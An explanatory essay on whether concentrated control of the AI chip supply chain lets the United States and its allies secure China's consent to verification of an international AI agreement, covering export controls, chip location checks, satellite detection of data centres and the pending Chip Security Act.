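# Supply-chain leverage and consent in the verification of AI computing power

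## What gives the United States and its allies power over AI chips?

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that do the huge amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run large AI models. Making them requires a chain of specialised firms, and at several stages only one to three firms in the world can do the work at scale. Most of these firms are headquartered in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that blocking it stops production. Supply-chain leverage is the power a state gains when others cannot easily get a good without its firms or its allies' firms. Since October 2022 the United States has used this leverage to restrict China's access to AI chips.

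Researchers who study international agreements on AI see a second use for this power over chips. If states agree to limit the training of powerful models, their compliance will have to be checked, and the handful of chip makers looks like a good place to start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware checks practicable is ending, while the checks a treaty would need most are still years from ready. A period in which all the necessary conditions hold at once is called a verification window. The objection to this idea is that a supplier can refuse to sell chips without anyone's permission, but inspectors need a rival's consent to enter its data centres. It is not obvious how the power to withhold chips leads to the power to inspect.

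### Why agreements focus on computing power

An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Data and algorithms are files, which people can copy and send anywhere. Compute is physical, which Ansari says gives it three properties. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can stop a particular buyer from getting a chip. And it is quantifiable, because engineers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, so a law can set a threshold, as the European Union's AI Act does at 10^25 operations.

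The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that compute is necessary, since the amount used to train the leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 in 2023 at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030.

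None of these properties is perfect. A count of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms get more from the same count. Ansari also points out that the existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves. More important for the argument about leverage, excludability is the only one of these properties that depends on who controls supply. A data centre draws the same power whoever made its chips, and its operations can be counted just as easily.

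### One chip from design to data centre

Nvidia's H200 is a useful chip to follow because it is a capable processor for training AI and the subject of the most contested recent change in US export rules.

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia is American, and so are most of its serious competitors, including AMD, Google, Amazon and Intel. Design is the weakest chokepoint, though, because Huawei in China designs AI chips too. American leverage at this stage comes partly from firms such as Cadence, which sell the specialised software engineers use to lay out and test circuits. The US government has been willing to negotiate over that leverage. In 2025 it told makers of design software that they needed a licence to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.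 Export Controls and China* (2025).

The finished design goes to a factory, or fab, which uses light to print it onto silicon wafers in a step called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. The machines produce this light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and less than 1 percent of the source's energy reaches the wafer. CSIS puts the initial cost of a machine above $100 million. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet light can print finer patterns, though not the finest, if the fab exposes each wafer several times. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, reached 7-nanometre production this way in 2022.

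ASML sells chipmaking machines, but TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the H200. The UN board estimates that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

The H200 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory chips, because a processor this fast would be idle much of the time if it had to fetch data from ordinary memory. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers of HBM in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM is scarce even for favoured buyers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) lists HBM and advanced packaging among the supplies that have not kept up with demand.

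Packaging joins the memory stacks to the processor. The leading method, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring between them. TSMC also dominates packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative at comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work).

The last stage, installation in a data centre, is less concentrated. A few firms make nearly all the chips, but outsiders cannot name the owners of millions of finished ones. Analysts often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the H200's predecessor. A site with 10 megawatts of power holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China,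 without naming owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown holders.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from the earlier stages that an agreement could track every new chip from the fab to a monitored building and, at worst, halt production. They assess only technical feasibility and set aside sovereignty and commercial objections, which is a large exclusion when some of the fabs are in China. Their list of chokepoints also shows how little of the chain is on American soil. ASML answers to the Dutch government, TSMC to Taiwan's, and two of the three memory makers to South Korea's. To use these firms as leverage, Washington needs either their governments' cooperation or a law that applies to goods made abroad, and it has sought both.

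### How an export control works

An export control is a national law that forbids firms from sending a listed good abroad without the government's permission. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes these controls, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the BIS list of controlled items, and the computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The entries describe technical performance instead of naming products, so companies can design chips that fall just below the limits. After the first controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the company produced the A800 and H800 for China, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second.

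An exporter of a listed item must apply for a licence if the destination, the buyer or the intended use requires one. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need licences to supply them with a much wider range of goods. The chance of approval depends heavily on the policy officials follow when reviewing an application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers regard this as a ban in practice. Applicants have a realistic chance of approval under case-by-case review.

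US export controls give the United States leverage over a Taiwanese fab because they also apply to some foreign-made goods. A foreign-made product is covered if it contains more than a minimal amount of American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product with no American parts can also be covered if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. BIS widened this rule in 2020 to stop chipmakers anywhere from using American tools to supply Huawei, and a version for advanced chips now applies worldwide.

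The rule can apply even to goods made in Germany. Two Bosch subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software there, in plants where some of the major equipment was itself a product of American technology, and some of the output went to Huawei. Bosch needed American licences for those goods and did not have them, so BIS fined it about $36 million in June 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of equipment that it had partly built in the United States and then assembled and tested in South Korea. That was twice the value of the transactions, the legal maximum. BIS can also put a foreign firm on the Entity List and cut off its supplies, which may be the worse threat for a company that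 depends on American tools.

The Biden administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment closer to American controls, though the Congressional Research Service notes that differences remain.

### US chip controls on China since 2022

Controls have generally tightened, with reversals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts".

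| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for the most powerful chips, including the A100 and H100, and for related chipmaking equipment | Congressional Research Service |
| 2023 | New performance measures bring in the A800 and H800; Nvidia responds with the weaker H20 | Congressional Research Service |
| 2024 | Controls extend to HBM and advanced packaging tools, and affect South Korean firms operating in China | Congressional Research Service |
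| 2025 | BIS issues a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January and abandons it in May; in August it approves H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2026 | Applications for the H200 and similar chips move from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with testing in a US laboratory and a 25% tariff | Congressional Research Service |
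| November 2026 | Licences become necessary for chips in data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in China | Morrison Foerster |

As of early December 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. BIS reviews applications for H200-class chips case by case. It has approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), but it is unclear how many have arrived. Applications for more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

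The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It deals with a gap in the earlier controls, under which a Chinese company that could not import chips could still rent time on them in, say, Malaysia. The rule requires a licence when such customers have access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, for a score near 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule also adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will travel on to China.

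Another control, the Affiliates Rule, would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule during trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

### Who has a chip, where it is and what it computes

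The UN board defines verification broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. In an agreement between states, it means checking that each state keeps its commitments. For AI chips, this involves asking who may obtain a chip, where it is, and what it is computing. To verify a treaty that capped the size of training runs, states would need to know what chips were computing, and they would need the other two answers to be sure they had counted every chip.

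Export controls address the first question directly, since a licence is a decision about a buyer. The H200 licences require the exporter to identify the downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026).

The controls only partly establish where chips are. The paperwork records where a chip was supposed to go. Tang and Tran observe that once a chip is inside China, its owner can redirect it and shell companies can hide who ends up with it, while American officials have little power to check. BIS has had difficulty inspecting even the end users there that hold its licences. Technology may narrow the gap. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate the country in which a chip is operating, and early prototypes of location checks are accurate to a few hundred miles, which is enough to flag a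 chip on the wrong continent but ambiguous near a border. As of February 2026, Nvidia's software appeared to work only on its newer Blackwell generation, which leaves out the H200, the chip that Washington had just agreed to sell.

Regulators can learn almost nothing from an export licence about what a chip is computing. The November rule, for example, exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos. Whether the exemption applies depends on what the chips are doing, which regulators in Washington cannot observe from shipping records. The H100 contains counters that log its operations, but Ansari notes that they exist for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence when an owner wants to deceive. Software classifiers have distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, using data such as power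 draw and network traffic. Those results come from cloud systems whose operators cooperated, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work.

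## Why might control over supply fail to make a treaty verifiable?

Inspectors can find out what a chip is computing only if its owner cooperates or its hardware keeps a record the owner cannot alter. Supporters of a verification window are counting on the hardware. Only a few firms can make advanced processors, so a few governments could require those firms to build meters, location checks and licence locks into every processor.

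### The closing-window argument

Ansari surveys twenty mechanisms, several of which would suit a treaty especially well. One is a tamper-resistant meter that counts the operations a chip performs. Another is a "guarantee processor", which shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, monitors the data going in and out, and produces records that an outsider can check. A third is a licence system in which the chip slows down or stops unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence.

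Buyers have little reason to want any of these, since each gives someone else information about their work or control over it. Ansari argues that concentrated manufacturing gives governments the leverage to mandate them. If the United States and its allies agreed to require a meter on every advanced chip before it left the fab, customers could not buy an equivalent chip elsewhere.

The leverage that comes from controlling the chip supply could fade. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, developers are learning to spread a training run over several smaller sites, and better algorithms need less hardware. Verification mechanisms take years to develop and more years to spread through the world's stock of chips. Ansari concludes that they must be ready before chip manufacturing spreads, or governments will have designs they can no longer impose.

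The argument is most persuasive when applied to purchases. A state that would never invite foreign inspectors into a data centre might still buy a chip with a meter in it if the alternative were a much worse chip. Selling a controlled good only to buyers who accept stated checks or limits is called conditional supply. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that regulators could introduce in about a year to establish where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They suggest that the same methods could later help to monitor international agreements.

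Governments also have a reason to keep the chip supply chain concentrated before anyone has agreed to a treaty. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. He rates an inability to track new chip production as difficult to reverse, but a refusal by states to accept international verification as reversible. Leaders can change their minds about inspectors much faster than anyone can reconcentrate an industry. Barnett therefore calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it.

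### The objection in five premises

According to this objection, the concentrated supply chain gives the United States and its allies real power, but not the kind a treaty needs.

1. Concentrated supply lets the United States and its allies deny advanced chips to China.
2. Denial does not require China's consent.
3. Verifying a treaty on the use of AI chips requires access to the chips, to the buildings that hold them, or to records that inspectors can test.
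4. Access inside a sovereign state requires that state's consent.
5. Leverage over supply does not secure that consent.

It follows that concentration does not make a treaty verifiable.

The first two premises describe what Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, call the "chokepoint effect", in which a state that controls a hub in a network denies adversaries access to it. Drezner (2020), summarising their work in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, notes that such a state may also be able to collect information there. One of Farrell and Newman's cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments. Banks send a message through SWIFT for every transfer, whereas a chip passes through the fab once. After that, the manufacturer learns nothing about what the chip computes unless the design provides for it, which is why so much of the closing-window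 argument depends on built-in meters.

On the third premise, even the technically focused proposals start with access to the chips. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten judge sufficient, for example, begins by giving inspectors ongoing physical access. Satellites can find a large data centre without anyone's permission, but they cannot show what its chips are computing.

Ansari largely concedes the fourth premise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for an AI inspectorate, operates with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off their facilities remotely. Ansari expects importing states to resist chips that a foreign government can disable, and acknowledges that the survey does not model who would support or oppose each mechanism. Yet the survey scores remote disablement highly for agreements between two states, and it describes American export controls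 as a unilateral version of such an agreement. That description omits the difficult step of giving China the information about American data centres that it would need before restraining itself. A control that Washington runs alone does not provide that information.

Built-in meters do not fully avoid this problem. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), hardware that enforces one country's export controls need not be trustworthy to other countries. A meter used in a treaty would have to satisfy both sides. It would also miss the chips China already owns and those Huawei designs.

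People draw two different conclusions from the five premises. The strong one is that no verification window ever existed, because the United States and its allies never had the means to obtain consent. The weaker one is that leverage helps but is not enough. Both rest on the first four premises, but they depend on different readings of "does not secure" in the fifth. The strong conclusion requires the phrase to mean that no offer or threat involving chips would ever turn a refusal into an acceptance, and it also requires that nothing else would have produced consent. If the phrase means only that leverage does not guarantee consent, there may have been a window whenever a state was close enough to agreeing that chips could change its decision.

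The history of arms control suggests that leverage is not necessary. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Neither controlled the other's supply of warheads. Some treaty designs still assume that leverage can help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes building on the export controls with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let members keep using AI chips under supervision, which its notes describe as a positive incentive to join.

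### When would each state agree?

A participation condition says when a party does at least as well by joining an agreement as by staying out. For China, a simple version is:

B + qS ≥ C + F

B is the value to China of verified American restraint. S is the value of the extra chips China would get by joining, beyond those it could make, smuggle, rent abroad or buy under existing licences if it refused. The condition multiplies S by q, the probability that the supplier keeps its promise.

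On the other side, C is the harm from disclosure. Inspectors counting training runs may also learn about military projects or commercial secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who regard this kind of exposure as the main obstacle to arms control. F is the AI progress that China would give up.

The United States has its own B, C and F. It receives no chips from the deal, so it has no S, and it bears a cost K for supplying a rival:

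B ≥ C + F + K

The numbers below are illustrative. They show how the parts interact, and nobody has measured them.

| State | Gains from joining | Costs of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, q = 0.5 | 3 + (0.5 × 4) = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Refuses |
| China, q = 0.8 | 3 + (0.8 × 4) = 6.2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Joins |
| United States | 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Refuses |

Without chips, China is 3 units short of agreeing. The offer is worth 4 units if China is certain to receive it, so China joins once q, the probability it assigns to receiving the chips, reaches 0.75. This illustrates the weaker conclusion that the same leverage can fail or succeed depending on whether China believes the promise.

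As Chinese chips improve, S shrinks, and the window closes once S drops below 3, because even a completely reliable promise is then too small. American policy can shrink S too. Every H200 that China can buy without accepting inspections at home improves its outside option and leaves less to offer in a treaty. Beijing can also shrink S, since it can approve imports selectively or make companies buy domestic chips as a condition, as Tang and Tran observe.

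The American row is a bigger problem for the closing-window argument. The United States refuses even if it loses nothing by supplying the chips, because 4 is still less than 5, and no amount of leverage over China would change that. The strong conclusion is therefore true in this example, but for a reason that the five premises omit. The premises concern China's consent, but mutual verification, in which each party both inspects and is inspected, also needs American consent.

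Both states would benefit if inspectors could check compliance while learning less about everything else. If this lowered China's C from 4 to 3, China would join at q = 0.5. At C = 1, it would join without being offered any chips. Better inspection methods could do more than a larger shipment to persuade China to join.

The condition also suggests caution about recent diplomacy. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side has explained how this will work. Neither agreement provides for inspections.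 Governments can make such agreements when C and F are close to zero, so these are weak evidence about what either government would accept when disclosure is costly.

### Why a dominant supplier may be hard to believe

The example treats S and q as separate numbers. In practice, the concentration of supply that makes the chips valuable also makes it easy for the supplier to cut them off later.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, study this problem for threats. A threat works only if the target believes that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will prevent it. Greater power makes the punishment more credible but the promise of restraint less credible. To test this, they presented a nationally representative sample of Americans with a hypothetical dispute with China, varying China's relative power and its record of restraint. When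 China was more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible. A record of restraint made the assurances more convincing. The experiment is only indirect evidence about governments, because the respondents were members of the public imagining a crisis, but Beijing might have the same doubts about a dominant chip supplier that these Americans had about a stronger China.

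With the earlier figures, an offer has to be worth at least 3 to China. A dominant supplier with S = 5 and q = 0.55 makes an offer worth 5 × 0.55 = 2.75, which is too little, while a less dominant one with S = 3.5 and q = 0.9 makes an offer worth 3.5 × 0.9 = 3.15, which is enough.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the conflict between threats and promises the "assurance dilemma". He reports that, depending on the method of counting, American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time. He also identifies three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies, and all of them could apply to chips:

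- **The coercer has other demands.** AI shares the agenda with tariffs and rare earths, so China could satisfy Washington on inspections and still lose its chips in a trade dispute.
- **Someone else can impose the punishment.** A president can promise chips that Congress later blocks.
- **Compliance reveals new information.** A full inventory would expose any smuggled chips and could invite further penalties.

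Pauly's remedies are to separate the demands, show control over potential spoilers, and tell the target what the coercer already knows. Washington has done little of the first two. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", because the administration relaxed controls on some chips while Congress pushed to tighten them. The comment is mainly about the trouble this causes for allies, but China can use the same record to estimate q.

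### What the model leaves out

The simplest thing the example leaves out is side payments. Even if its units were money, China's gain would be too small to make up the American shortfall of 2, because China gains only 0.2 from joining at q = 0.8 and only 1 if the promise is certain. It would work better for China to offer something it can supply easily and the United States values highly, and rare earths are an obvious candidate. A promise to supply them would add a supply term to the American condition, but the United States would then have its own doubts about whether China would keep its word.

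In the model, refusal also carries no penalty. A credible threat would make refusing less attractive, but the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so it can no longer threaten to introduce controls. It can only threaten to tighten them or offer to relax them. China can also threaten in return. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that Beijing's licensing of rare earths and other critical minerals has turned export controls into a "two-way leverage contest".

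Neither China nor the United States is a single decision-maker. A deal might benefit chip buyers but harm the military through the disclosures it requires. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint. Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*. The same essay notes that the IAEA already carries out treaty-based inspections in China alongside two Chinese nuclear authorities, so domestic institutions there do not rule out foreign inspectors.

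Cheating is the omission that matters most for leverage. A state might join and then secretly resume training, which would make the other side's B worth much less than it thought. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Each country must expect to gain more from the pause than it spends on monitoring, and the monitoring must be sufficient to make secret progress not worth the risk. In Gan's illustrative example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, and the monitoring needed at the start uses about 0.86 of that, leaving 0.64. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the loss of security from transparency. If that loss were above 0.64 for either country, it would refuse.

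The model can also be used to test a common defence of export controls, that China will agree to a pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing. A weaker follower needs less monitoring, but at first the agreement as a whole needs just as much. Gan uses a one-quarter cut in the follower's own research speed as a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions. This lengthens the time the follower would need to catch up with a paused leader from 12 months to 13.5, and by Gan's formula, the monitoring needed to deter the follower at the start falls by about 11 percent. The total does not fall because the same monitoring must also deter the leader, and Gan assumes a fixed 12 months in which to catch a leader that cheats. The saving appears only later in the pause, when growing computing power has cut the follower's catch-up time below 12 months. If the follower had as much computing power as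 the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

But a follower that expects to lose also has less reason to sign. Gan's agreement preserves each country's expected share of strategic control, so a follower with a small share would lock in a poor position by signing. If the leader would win 55 percent of control in a race instead of 50, the agreement holds until month 10.8 of the pause instead of month 18.9. Export controls could therefore reduce the inspection a treaty needs while making China less willing to sign one.

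## What can be checked without the consent of the state being checked?

A state can do some of the monitoring in Gan's model without the other state's agreement. It can photograph data centres from orbit, and its customs officers know which chips have left its ports. The objection's third premise, that verifying a treaty requires access to chips, buildings or testable records, is therefore too broad. Whether it holds depends mainly on whether a rule concerns the existence of a data centre or the work done inside it.

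### Three classes of method

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance with an agreement and sorts them by whose cooperation each needs. National technical means, a term from arms control, are methods a state can use without permission from the state it is watching. Access-dependent methods are inspections, which require the suspected state to let inspectors in. Hardware-dependent methods use features of the chips, so they need rules that bind chip manufacturers.

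The first five methods in the table are national technical means, the next three depend on access, and the last two depend on hardware. The final column is an addition to the scheme.

| Method | What it observes | Whose permission it needs | Does control over chip supply help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Nobody's for satellites; aircraft need access to the airspace | No |
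| Whistleblowers | What insiders know about hidden sites or work | Nobody's, though the state can obstruct contact | No |
| Energy monitoring | The size and pattern of a site's electricity use | The utility's, unless spies obtain the data | No |
| Customs data | Movements of chips and equipment | The governments that hold the records | Yes, because exporting states hold their own records |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | The banks or governments that hold the records | Partly, if the seller or its bank is in an allied state |
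| Data centre inspections | Installed chips, activity logs and training records | The host state's | Only as an inducement |
| Fab inspections | The number and type of chips produced | The state where the fab is | Yes, for fabs in allied states |
| Developer inspections | Code, documents and interviews with staff | The host state's | Only as an inducement |
| Chip location tracking | Roughly where a chip is | The manufacturer's government; the buyer accepts it by buying | Yes, for exported chips |
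| Chip-based reporting | Whether a chip is doing prohibited work | The manufacturer's government; the buyer accepts it by buying | Yes, for exported chips |

Several of the national technical means depend on cooperation that the state being checked can refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring requires a utility's cooperation, which a rival state can withhold, and that a state can refuse overflights. A state can also stop employees from contacting outsiders. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but interviewers would need access. Satellites are the main exception, though even they work better under agreements such as the START treaties, which committed each side not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

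Some fab inspections are easier to arrange than their classification suggests. Inspectors at TSMC would need Taiwan's permission, not Beijing's, and they would learn about chips bound for every customer. They could also estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines. Because chip supply is so concentrated, they could check chips bound for China without China's consent. But these inspections would not show what happens to chips after they leave the fab, and they would not cover chips that SMIC makes in China.

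### How small a data centre can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how detection changes as data centres shrink. The most useful visible sign is cooling. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it typically uses tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove their heat. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out.

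A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually has air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers, and these chillers are also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has cooling units like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. It has no distinctive feature that an analyst could search for from above.

The evidence on how well satellites detect data centres comes from a single open project, a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This fits the account of cooling, but the sample supports only a loose conclusion about where detection fails. The four missed sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the classifier was not tested on any site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. With only four small sites in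 the sample, a classifier that finds half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time.

The share of real data centres that a classifier finds also doesn't account for false alarms, which matter a great deal when analysts are searching a country the size of China. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show detection is possible at 10 megawatts but cannot establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers.

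Small data centres are similarly hard to identify from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses some Chinese sites. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a data centre that small.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. They describe concealment as under-investigated, and the range is wide for that reason.

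Combining methods should help. If two methods each miss 30 percent of sites, and their failures are independent, together they miss only 9 percent. But a government that hides a site will presumably try to defeat every method it knows about, so the methods may tend to fail together in the cases that matter most.

### Why finding a data centre does not show what it computes

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, and the building and its cooling equipment look much the same from above in either case. Training produces distinctive traffic as thousands of chips exchange updates to the model, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the site's internal network.

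An observer can learn a little more from a site's electricity use, which limits how much computing the site can have done. Suppose each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision. A 100-megawatt site, with about 100,000 of them, would perform roughly 10^26 operations in a month. An observer who knew the site's power use could conclude that it had not completed a training run of 10^27 operations that month, but could not tell whether it had spent the month on one run of 10^26, a hundred runs of 10^24, or running a popular chatbot for its users.

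Nuclear arms control had a comparable problem, because satellites could be used to count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia, therefore allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors could confirm the number of warheads on a deployed missile.

Even a visit to a data centre may not reveal unauthorised AI training. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect it. Someone walking through the building could count the processors and still not know what they had been used for the week before.

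### Location checks on exported chips

Hardware-dependent methods seem to avoid the need for consent, because a chip can send information out of a building that inspectors are not allowed to enter. Of these methods, location checks are the closest to routine use.

The most practical design for locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a challenge to the chip, the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. Congestion can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but not nearer. Several servers in different places can narrow the area.

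Avellar and Grunewald consider this method relatively cheap because it uses security features that chips already have. It gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They propose using it as an alarm that prompts a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Video is easier to fake, and physical visits are expensive for BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. Under an agreement between rivals, the alarm can work from abroad, but an inspector following it up also needs permission to enter the building.

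Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require such checks from "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, using its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It has given no start date. The software estimates location from server data and signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is well under 1 percent of the 20.2 million leading chips in Epoch AI's count. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the software is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This would usually identify the country and perhaps the city, but not the building.

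### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of check. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to do so. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, quotes the text and notes that the department could satisfy the law by choosing any one of about four kinds of mechanism.

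The choice of verification method largely determines whether the act would produce a check that works without consent. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals among the options. Of these, only location signals work at a distance. An attestation is only a company's word, and an inspection requires entry to a foreign building.

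The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to impose its own tracking requirement makes his account easier to believe, at least for newer chips.

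Lawmakers plan to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding the act and two other export-control bills to the package. This was the last approval supporters needed to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and none of the three bills was law. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

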